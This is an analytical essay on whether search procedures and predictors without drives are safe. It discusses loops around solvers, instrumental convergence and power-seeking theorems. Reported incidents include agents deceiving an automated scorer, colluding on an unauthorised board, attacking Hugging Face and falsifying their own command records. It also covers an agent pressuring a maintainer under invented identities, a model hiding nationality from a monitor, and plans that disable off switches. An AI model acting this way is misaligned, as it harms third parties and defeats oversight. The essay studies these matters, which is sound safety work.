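where Q is the Predictor's estimate. In the petrol example, the answer is 0.5. In the bank example there are three answers, and the scaffold has to choose between them by an explicit rule that people can audit. It might choose the answer with the lowest predicted chance of harm, and so publish 10%. The system then does select an announcement for its effects, but it does so in code that people can read instead of in learned numbers. The scaffold also has a guardrail. It asks the Predictor how much the release of an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

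One of their examples shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A marker moves left or right along a number line. The Predictor announces the chance that it will move right, and any announcement from 1/4 to 3/4 becomes the true chance. The Predictor could therefore keep the marker near 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right, without ever making a false forecast.

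The formal version of consequence-invariance blocks this by treating equally likely futures alike. Each future in which the marker ends near 10 has an equally likely mirror image in which it ends near −10. If a Predictor that meets the condition pushes the marker right at −5, it must push it left equally strongly at 5, so it cannot keep the marker near 10. It could still keep the marker near 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also do not expect a partly trained Predictor to meet the condition exactly, so they require it of the training process instead.

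Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would raise the odds of the specified harm beyond a set threshold despite the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users, making 100 wrong safety judgements about each. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

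They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the argument is weakest when mistakes share a cause. A network that wrongly treats one kind of flattery as harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes as a result, and the share of such networks could be much closer to one in 100. Neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues say that experiments could show that R is too large but could not by themselves prove that it is small.

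The design was still a specification when this analysis was published in July 2026. The analysis states what the conversion of sources has to achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. Its accuracy results apply in the limit of growing data and computation, and it leaves tests of several key assumptions to future work. The approach would also burden developers, because the Predictor may not start from an existing language model and they would have to give up reinforcement learning on outcomes when training it.

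### Asking a predictor for plans

A predictor trained this way can still become part of a planner. A short program could list possible plans, use the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and return the plan most likely to succeed. This is essentially Karnofsky's pseudocode from 2011, with the Predictor in place of the prediction function that worried Tallinn. The Predictor's training does not reward influence, but the search scores plans by their consequences.

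Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their guarantees concern goals that might arise inside the Predictor, and they say a system built around it may be an agent even if the Predictor is not. They intend some systems to work that way, with a guardrail to block harmful actions. *AI Safety* (September 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the system also relies on independent verification and operational controls.

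The guardrail is also an evaluator, so a strong search can find its mistakes, especially if harmful plans tend to achieve the goal more reliably than safe ones. The theorem does not cover this case, because Bengio and colleagues exclude hostile queries and the safety of agents built on the Predictor from its scope.

They also rely on the Predictor keeping no memory between queries, which makes following a strategy over time harder. But a program that calls the Predictor in a loop can supply that memory by storing the result of each step.

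## How repeated calls to a solver can pursue a goal

Step 4 of the argument is that a system built around a search procedure is not dangerous as an agent, no matter how strong the search is. A loop that repeatedly calls a very simple solver is enough to test this.

### A loop around a solver with no memory

A trolley stands on a straight track, 5 metres from a loading bay at position 0. A motor can shift it by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 metres at a time. Given the trolley's position x, the solver returns

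argmax −|x + u|

where u ranges over the five moves. In other words, it returns the move that would leave the trolley closest to the bay. It keeps no record of earlier calls and stops after each answer. A short script reads the trolley's position, calls the solver, makes the move and starts again.

From position 5 the solver returns −2, −2 and −1, and the trolley reaches the bay. If someone then pushes the trolley 3 metres away, the next two calls return −2 and −1, and it is back at the bay. Another program might work out the whole plan at the start, −2, −2, −1, and never revise it. The two arrangements differ only after the push:

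| Event | Solver called in a loop | Plan computed once |
|---|---|---|
| Start | At 5 | At 5 |
| First move | −2, to 3 | −2, to 3 |
| Second move | −2, to 1 | −2, to 1 |
| Third move | −1, to 0 | −1, to 0 |
| Someone pushes the trolley by +3 | At 3 | At 3 |
| Fourth move | −2, to 1 | None, stays at 3 |
| Fifth move | −1, to 0 | None, stays at 3 |

The fixed plan was perfect when the program computed it. It would also leave the trolley at 3 if the push came between two of the plan's moves, because the program never checks the trolley's position again.

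The loop is an optimising system in Flint's sense, since it brings the trolley to the bay from many starting points and despite pushes. The solver alone only turns one number into another. The loop fails if the trolley rolls back 3 metres after every move, because the solver keeps returning −2 and the trolley ends each round a metre further away. It also fails if someone wires the motor backwards. The same answers then send the trolley from 5 to 7, 9 and 11, because nothing corrects the solver's prediction of what its moves do.

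Suppose that the staff want the trolley at position 2, but a designer has typed 0 by mistake. Each time a worker pushes the trolley to 2, the next call returns −2 and the system moves it back to 0. The system undoes every correction, even though the solver has no drive or memory and nothing in the system represents the worker.

This is a harmless example of the behaviour that step 4 rules out. The solver fits the first two steps of the argument, but the system around it still works against the people who use it. It isn't dangerous, because the worker can switch off the motor or correct the target, and none of the five moves could prevent that. The system persists because the loop keeps calling the solver. How much harm this persistence can do depends on which moves are available and how well the solver chooses among them.

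### Looking further ahead

A solver that scores only the next position does badly when its moves have lasting effects. Suppose the trolley is heavy and starts at rest. Each move now changes its speed by −1, 0 or 1 metre per second, and the trolley then rolls for a second at the new speed. The one-step solver takes the trolley through positions 4 and 2 to the bay at 0, but the trolley arrives at 2 metres per second and rolls past. It stops at −1 for a second and then rolls back to the bay.

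A better solver evaluates the next five moves together and returns the sequence that keeps the total distance from the bay smallest. From position 5, it finds a sequence that passes through 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0, so the trolley slows down in time and stops at the bay. The script executes only the first move, then measures the trolley's position and speed and calls the solver again for a new sequence of five. If someone pushes the trolley, the next sequence starts from wherever it has ended up.

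Model predictive control pursues a goal through repeated calls to a solver, and engineers have used it since the 1970s to run oil refineries and chemical plants. The controller has a model of the plant, an objective, a horizon of a set number of steps, and a solver. It can hold a temperature steady for months even though each call looks only a short way ahead, so a short horizon in each call does not limit how long the whole system pursues its target.

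The system's goal lies in the objective, and it persists because the script passes the same objective to the solver on every call. If the script alternated between targets of 0 and 5, the original light trolley would move back and forth between 5 and 3 forever. The system would then have no single destination, even though each call would work as well as before.

The light trolley's position is the only record of progress the system needs. The solver doesn't have to store a record of its two earlier moves, because the trolley is now 4 metres nearer. Engineers who inspected the solver would find no stored plan or record of past failures.

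### A model without wants proposes a loop

A language model used by itself resembles the trolley's solver. It receives a text and returns a continuation, and nothing passes to the next call unless someone includes it in the next text. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a LessWrong post by Veedrac, imagines an extremely capable model of this kind and lists reasons to think it safe. The model has no wants, cannot plan for longer than one pass through its network allows (roughly ten seconds of human thought, by Veedrac's estimate), learns nothing from one call to the next, and doesn't know what day it is or who is using it.

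The user in the story asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The model names two online shops. The user asks for a better way, and the model prints a script of a few lines that would

1. ask the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips,
2. ask it, in a separate call for each idea, for code that carries the idea out, and
3. run that code.

Veedrac argues that a hidden motive isn't needed to explain this answer. The model only had to infer that, because language models can write simple programs, a script using one might get more paperclips. It lacked accurate information about how it was being run, so it made up a plausible name for the command that calls it. The user reads the script, decides not to run it and follows the original advice.

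Otherwise, Veedrac writes, the script might have crashed, or it might have placed a dozen orders and sent thousands of emails. In the worst case, one call returns a suggestion to measure the time left and pass the result to later calls, which requires the generated code to rebuild the script that called it. Later calls add ways to recover from errors, spread the work over more computers and store results in a database. One branch of this system becomes better organised than the rest and shuts them down. Each call to the model is still as short as before, but an organisation has developed around the model in its prompts and files.

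The model's first version of the script is closer to the fixed plan than to the trolley's loop. It collects its ideas once and tries them in turn, without passing the result of any attempt to later calls. Veedrac already calls it an agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. It barely qualifies under Flint's definition, since a failed order would not change what it did next. It starts to steer toward the goal only when later calls receive information about what earlier ones achieved.

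That worst case requires a long series of generated programs to work, and Veedrac doesn't estimate how likely that is. One reader asked why a model without any conception of itself would notice that it was part of a badly coordinated agent. Veedrac answered that the prompt can supply this information. If the prompt describes a system of repeated calls and asks which tasks would best advance the system's goal, a competent continuation will suggest ways to coordinate the calls, whether or not the model represents the description as true.

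The essay's main claim is that the danger comes from very good answers, and that agents are one of the tools such answers involve. If the user forbids the model to call itself, its answer can be to call a different model. If the user asks only for advice on building a paperclip factory, the best advice may be a design for self-replicating machines that anyone could later misuse. In the comments, Veedrac wrote that being an agent is "primarily a way to actualize power, rather than a source of it". Dogs, for example, are agents, but few people consider them a threat to humanity.

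### Whether the loop adds any power

One reader summarised the essay as saying that agency is "orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. Veedrac accepted this as a reasonable takeaway. A critic on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, called the claim clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. The critic also thought the essay was more a story than an argument, and that it started from an intuition and built explanations around it.

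In the exchange that followed, Veedrac defended the narrower claim that working out the steps of a plan is a different skill from executing them or wanting them executed, and that agency mostly concerns the execution. The critic objected that people have to think while they carry out a plan as well as beforehand, so imagining an agent that merely executes a finished plan is misleading. People often say that only one line of code separates an oracle from an agent. The critic thought this was true in the limit of unlimited ability but confused people about realistic systems.

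Veedrac replied that the model in the story produces each step when asked, rather than planning everything in advance, and that "optimization power" refers to its ability to produce a good next step given what has happened so far. The critic then admitted that they had not read the essay carefully and might have misunderstood it, but said the objection still applied.

The trolley example supports Veedrac's distinction between the solver, which picks the next move, and the script, which makes it. An engineer could replace either without changing the other. But the loop also adds to what the solver can achieve. Suppose the light trolley's solver can choose only −1, 0 or 1. When called in a loop, it takes five moves to reach the bay and three more to return after the push. The program that could use larger moves, but computed a perfect plan only once, leaves the trolley 3 metres away. The weaker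 solver gets the better result because it receives new information after each move. "Orthogonal" is therefore too strong, at least where the surroundings can change during the task.

This matters for step 4 because judging a solver by its single answers can underestimate the system built around it. A model might plan a long project poorly in a single answer and still complete it by trying something, reading the error message and trying again.

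### What language-model agents did in 2026

Companies now routinely build such loops for commercial reasons. A program sends a language model a description of a task and the commands the model can use. The model returns text that contains a command. The program executes the command, adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again. The goal is in the task description, and most of the memory is in the growing transcript.

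On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a test that launched tens of thousands of these agents. Each had to exploit a software weakness to obtain a secret string and was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the following five days. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many of the agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents began to communicate through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

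Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the secret strings without doing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the strings, so hundreds of them worked for days on ways to deceive it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have handed in the strings and passed.

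Much of the memory behind this effort was stored outside any single agent. The system sometimes reset an agent's workspace, which returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but its messages on the board remained. The agent that founded the board passed its research to a later agent with the same task, which issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the result. The goal of passing their own tests does not explain that behaviour. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they expected the research to be widely useful and partly because they tended to help their peers, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

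Many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators of the attack that investigators had identified. The investigators could not establish why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly because it had produced nothing useful about the scorer. The messages were still on the board, but they could have no further effect until something called a model to read them.

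The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, discovered a second case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attempted a cyber security challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

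In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press a real maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

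AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within its intended limits, but agents also did this when the instructions were correct. It is unclear how far the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

Like the trolley after a push, these agents took another route when they met an obstacle. The trolley had only five moves, but an agent that can write text and run commands has an enormous number, including sending messages to people who can remove the obstacle.

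### Why these cases say little about solvers without drives

A defender of step 4 can reasonably answer that these models were not bare search procedures. Their developers had trained them to complete long tasks, and reinforcement learning of that kind can strengthen any disposition that helps a model keep going until it succeeds. OpenAI calls the main model in the Hugging Face attack "highly persistent" and has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Training may therefore have built this persistence into the models' weights before the July test.

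AISI's figures support this reply to some extent, because it put different models into similar loops:

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2, both in one run |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The other five models showed none of this behaviour, which suggests that the loop alone doesn't produce it. But models differ in ability as well as persistence, and a less able model might not find these routes however long it tried. Most of the 17 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the table doesn't give a reliable rate for any model.

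The Hugging Face case is a weaker comparison. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity and the persistent model for most of the rest. These shares don't show which model's agents were more likely to take part, because we don't know how many agents ran on each model. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

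A more informative experiment would run a model trained only to predict text in the same loop, with the same tools and impossible tasks, and compare it with an equally capable version trained to finish long tasks. If only the second model took unsanctioned actions, the main cause would be its training. If both did, the loop would be enough to produce such actions without that training.

For now, the case against step 4 as a general rule depends on the trolley, where anyone can verify that the solver has no drive. The incidents are evidence for a different claim, that a system whose central part only returns text can do things in the world that its operators neither requested nor expected, and can continue after people object.

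### Having a person approve each step

Veedrac concedes that the story ends safely because the user doesn't run the script. Refusing was easy, but it might have been much harder if an intelligent agent had been trying to get the script run. This suggests that a person could break the loop by inspecting every step before the program executes it.

One reader of the essay pointed to a program that let people operate a computer in plain English through GPT-3, a language model of the time. Veedrac replied that code written by GPT-3 did not threaten humanity, and didn't want "avoid running generated code" to be the only lesson people took away, because text can affect the world in many other ways. The reader agreed about GPT-3 and called the remark half a joke, but was serious that if a model like the one in the story exists, "someone is going to run that code", and somebody could build a tool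 that runs it at the press of a button.

Adding a person does not by itself break the loop. A worker who pushes the trolley by whatever distance the solver displays will bring it to the bay just as the motor does. Approval makes a difference only if the person refuses some steps and can tell which to refuse. With the mistyped target, no single move looks wrong, so the worker can notice the mistake only by seeing where the moves are leading.

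It also matters what happens after a refusal. The trolley's solver has no record of it, so the next call returns the same move. Suppose a reviewer recognises 99% of harmful steps, and a loop proposes 50 of them. If the reviewer only rejects each one and lets the loop continue, and if the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

If the reviewer instead shuts the system down the first time they recognise a proposed step as harmful, harm gets through only if they miss the first harmful step, which has a 1% chance of happening. The reviewer is equally likely to spot a harmful step in both cases. Most of the protection comes from ending the run when they spot one.

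With a language model, the refusal usually becomes part of the transcript, so the next proposal can take account of it. This is useful when the reviewer's objection leads to a better plan, but it may also make later steps harder to judge, because the model can use the objection to write a more convincing version. In the AISI case, the agent used false identities to try to obtain approval, and the maintainer refused a harmful step under pressure. The case does not test step-by-step approval, because the maintainer was not there to supervise the agent and had no warning that an agent was involved. A member of the public who received suspicious code from the agent also took care to open it in an isolated environment. AISI nevertheless considered the margin of safety narrow in several instances, because it depended on people's vigilance.

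Reviewers also need a definition of a step. A person who approved the script in Veedrac's story would decide once, and the script would then run whatever code later calls produced. For approval to cover the whole loop, the program has to stop again before it executes anything a new call has produced. The code a reviewer approves must also be the code that runs. In the Hugging Face case, METR found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its own commands. The ones METR noticed were small tests meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. But a reviewer who relied on such a record would have approved something other than what the computer did.

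Human review also takes a lot of time. Reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take about 580 hours, and the full transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable. Step-by-step approval is practical for an assistant that proposes ten readable actions in an afternoon. With hundreds of agents working at once, people would have to approve actions in batches or let software choose which ones to show them, and that software would be another evaluator that makes mistakes.

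AISI is adding finer controls on which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. These remedies rely less on judging individual steps. Like the trolley's short list of moves, the internet controls limit what even a persistent loop can do. Engineers have to decide in advance which connections a task needs, and every connection they allow gives the solver more plans to choose from.

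## Why high-scoring plans may include gaining resources and avoiding shutdown

A larger set of plans may include one that disables the machine's off switch, and a solver can return that plan without any wish to survive. Suppose a delivery robot can make one delivery an hour for n hours, but there is a 0.5 probability that the staff will switch it off after the first hour. A solver scores plans by the expected number of deliveries. It considers two:

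- The robot ignores the switch. It makes one delivery in the first hour and has an even chance of making the other n − 1. The expected total is 1 + 0.5(n − 1), or (n + 1)/2.
- The robot spends the first hour disabling the switch and makes a delivery in every remaining hour. The total is n − 1.

| Hours available (n) | Ignore the switch | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
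| 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 7 |

Disabling the switch scores higher only when n exceeds 3. The calculation gives no value to the robot being on. If a spare robot took over the round whenever the staff switched off the first one, a plan that left the switch alone would lead to n deliveries, and the solver would choose that plan.

Disabling the switch and gaining resources are both instrumental steps, meaning they are useful for many different final goals. Suppose nobody will switch off the robot, and it can spend the first hour fetching a trailer that lets it make two deliveries an hour instead of one. Over n hours, it then makes 2(n − 1) deliveries instead of n, which is more whenever n exceeds 2. If the trailer belongs to another crew, the deliveries that crew loses don't affect the score unless the objective counts them.

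### What the calculation needs

The threshold of three hours comes from the particular numbers. Let p be the probability of shutdown and c the number of deliveries the robot gives up to disable the switch. Ignoring the switch yields n − p(n − 1) deliveries on average, and disabling it yields n − c. Disabling therefore scores higher when

n > 1 + c/p

If the risk of shutdown is one in a hundred and disabling the switch still takes an hour, the threshold rises to 101 hours. If the risk is one half but the robot can disable the switch in six minutes, the threshold falls to 1.2 hours.

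Even with a long enough horizon, the search will return a plan that disables the switch only if three other conditions hold. The world model has to include the switch, because otherwise it predicts n deliveries even for a plan that leaves the switch alone. The candidates have to include a plan that disables the switch, unlike the airport planner's candidates, which are all routes. The objective has to score plans by their consequences. If it scored them by how closely they followed the depot's written procedure, deliveries later in the day would not raise a plan's score.

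Finally, disabling the switch raises the score only if the objective doesn't penalise interference too heavily. In the original example, a penalty worth k deliveries raises the threshold to 3 + 2k hours, so a penalty of 10 deliveries protects the switch for up to 23 hours, but not for a week. Designers could forbid disabling the switch altogether, but the solver might then return a plan that parks the robot where the staff can't reach it. A ban works only if it covers every plan that has the same effect.

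### Omohundro's drives

Before the dispute about tool AI, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He also expected them to improve themselves and, with some exceptions, to protect their utility functions from modification.

Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. A system can have such a tendency without having an urge. The delivery planner has a drive towards self-protection in this sense, although no part of it is trying to raise a stored number. Step 1 of the argument for the safety of search procedures can therefore be true of a program that has Omohundro's drives. His argument assumes a system that seeks goals, so it doesn't apply to a satisfiability solver working on a puzzle.

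Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The delivery robot is only one case with one goal, so supporting the thesis requires an argument that covers many goals at once.

### Counting the goals that favour survival

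*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of this argument. It considers an agent in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, which earns as much reward as possible.

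"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state roughly as the best result an agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose the states' rewards are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An agent that can settle permanently in any one of k states can then expect a long-run reward of k/(k + 1). This expected reward is 1/2 at a dead end, 2/3 with a choice of two states, and 3/4 with a choice of three.

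The proof works by counting. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
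|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

If death is best in an order, swapping its utility with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it with the apple's makes the apple best. Each such order therefore yields two orders in which survival is best. Different orders never yield the same one, so survival is best in four of the six orders and death in two. With a thousand outcomes that require survival, death would be best in only one of every 1,001 orders.

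Turner and colleagues extend this from single outcomes to sets of possible futures. Suppose the futures available after going right include a copy of those available after going left, but with different states. Swapping the rewards of corresponding states turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards, at least as many favour right as favour left.

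A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so it has only one long-run future. If other lasting states are available, most rearrangements of the rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown and end up in one of those states. This result assumes the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. The hour the robot spends on the switch would not lower that average, so this is the most favourable case for disabling the switch.

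The action that leads to more power isn't always the best choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. This is possible because power is an average over goals, so an action can lead to more power by being much better for a minority of goals, even if it is slightly worse for the rest.

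The "most" in the theorem counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but designers don't choose reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones, and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. The theorem therefore shows that an arbitrary goal tends to favour survival under its conditions, but doesn't give the probability that a particular product will resist shutdown.

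### Rules other than maximisation

Real systems rarely find the optimal policy, and many search procedures stop at a good answer. Turner and Tadepalli therefore replaced the optimal agent with any decision rule that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and assigns a probability to each outcome. A rule is retargetable from death to survival if, whenever it chooses death, an allowed change to its setting would make it choose survival.

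One of their rules takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. This rule doesn't maximise anything, but five of its six settings lead to survival. Another rule picks one of the three outcomes at random, so it survives two times out of three. A rule that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it. In general, if each setting that leads to death can be matched with n settings that lead to survival, and no survival setting is matched more than once, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

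A rule that picks outcomes at random usually keeps the player alive because most of the outcomes on the list require him to be alive. The rule isn't pursuing power in the ordinary sense, so "seek" in the paper's title describes where systems tend to end up. Because the theorem assumes no motive, it is more relevant to solvers without drives. The result also suggests that a solver isn't safe merely because it fails to find the highest-scoring answer.

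Turner and Tadepalli's example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* shows why the argument from counting reward functions needs an objective about consequences. The player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose going down is the only way to survive. If reward functions score the first action itself, most of them favour one of the other four actions, and the player dies. If they score the states that follow, most favour going down.

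How retargetable an algorithm is also depends on its ability. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the game's first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms could not make it go there. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better and so is probably far more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, which would make these tendencies stronger as AI improves. They list exceptions, including systems that are retargetable only over actions, not final outcomes.

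### Useful to have and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that power would be useful to have with the claim that pursuing it would be rational. A fortune would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he values his time more than the money. The delivery robot with two hours available is in the same position. If its switch were already disabled, its expected total would rise from 1.5 deliveries to 2, but disabling the switch would mean giving up a whole delivery.

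Gallow asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were a random sample. Suppose every possible world has the same expected value, high and low values are equally likely, and knowing the value of one world doesn't help predict the value of another. Then, in a single decision, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse, even if A means survival.

He does find some biases. Under a further assumption about how desires are distributed, the agent is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. In many simple cases it tends to preserve its current desires. It also tends to choose options that lead to further choices. Suppose a different prize is on offer each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game. The first prize is the agent's favourite only one time in ten, so the agent turns it down nine times out of ten.

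An agent can be biased towards having more choices later and still risk its own survival. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again after every round it survives. Most possible plans begin by playing, so an agent with random desires would probably risk death at the start. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but gives only weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

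Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies with a partial defence. He measures power by the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it allows an improvement in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and will accept a small loss to get there. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a destroyed agent can bring about only one distribution, and a surviving agent could presumably bring about the same one by doing nothing.

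Gallow and Tarsney reach different results partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow includes how a result came about, so an agent may care whether it got there by staying on or by letting people switch it off. Tarsney lets both routes lead to the same outcome. An objective that counts only parcels fits Tarsney's description, since ten parcels score the same whether or not the switch is disabled. An objective that also scores respect for the staff's decisions is closer to Gallow's. The disagreement matters less for a solver whose objective people can read, because they can calculate directly which plan scores highest.

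Tarsney also proves that power cannot rank every pair of options. Suppose there are four outcomes and two options:

- Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely.
- Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6.

An agent that is content with any outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from A and 5/6 from B. An agent that wants just one of the four outcomes gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B. Without information about the agent's goals, nobody can predict which option it will choose. Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal, than for agents in a world like today's, where pursuing power requires sacrifices and is risky.

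One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer, as when the staff want to turn the robot off but its plan requires it to stay on.

Two further objections concern goals themselves. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the case for convergence needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. A solver's objective supplies that account, because a step promotes the goal if it raises the expected score. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals, arguing that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure of rationality.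 A commenter replied that developers will probably build systems that judge the whole future by their present values, as the outcome-ranker does. The delivery example doesn't depend on this dispute, since the solver makes the whole plan in one call with one objective.

### How far an agent would go

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if many agents will pursue power, it doesn't follow that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He argues that neither the informal arguments nor the power-seeking theorems establish that agents will pursue that much power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which may seek power without wanting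 to destroy every competitor.

This is a serious objection to predictions of human extinction, but a weaker defence of step 4, because a robot that disables its own off switch works against its staff without threatening humanity. Thorstad's explanation for not robbing banks also relies on the other things he values. The parcel objective counts only deliveries, so its designers would have to add any value meant to outweigh the extra deliveries.

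Thorstad believes language models make this easier, because people no longer have to write their values as a simple formula. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

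The exchange shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan when someone described it. But this was a single conversation in which the model could not act, and nothing was searching for plans whose harm the model would miss. A model may also recognise that a step is wrong and still take it. OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 even though they recognised that it was unethical.

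### Instrumental steps in trained language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) report in *MONA* that reinforcement learning taught language models to take instrumental steps. They trained versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-stage tasks.

In one task, the model writes test cases for a programming problem described in plain English. It earns reward if the tests are valid and correct, whether or not they cover the problem well. It then writes a program, which earns reward for passing those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over both stages, so the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which a trivial program could pass. If the problem were to identify prime numbers, for example, the model could test only primes and submit a program that always answers yes.

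The easy tests were correct, so the model lost no reward for them at the first stage, and they made the second stage much easier. The model had gained control over part of its own evaluation, and over ten training runs the measured reward became high, but the programs did poorly on separate, high-quality tests.

In the other task, the model handled simulated loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan would perform. It first rewrote each application and then decided whether to accept it. A monitor checked the rewritten text for references to nationality. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hid the nationality in the text in a way the monitor missed, then used it to decide.

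Farquhar and colleagues designed these tasks to reward such strategies, so the results do not show how often the strategies arise in ordinary products. Neither task involves an off switch. The experiments do show that a model can learn to take a step because of its effect on later reward, without being instructed to seek influence or evade anyone.

### Shortening the horizon

In the original example, a solver whose objective covers no more than three hours gains nothing by disabling the switch, even if a loop calls the solver all day. But a short horizon removes the incentive only if disabling the switch takes a lot of time or effort. If it takes six minutes, a two-hour horizon is long enough to make it worthwhile.

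A short horizon also rules out useful preparation. Fetching the trailer raises the number of deliveries from 8 to 14 over eight hours but gains nothing over two, so a solver with a two-hour horizon would not favor plans that include it.

Farquhar and colleagues try to keep such preparation while removing the reward for harmful schemes. Their method, MONA, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions that maximise

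reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

reward now + approval now

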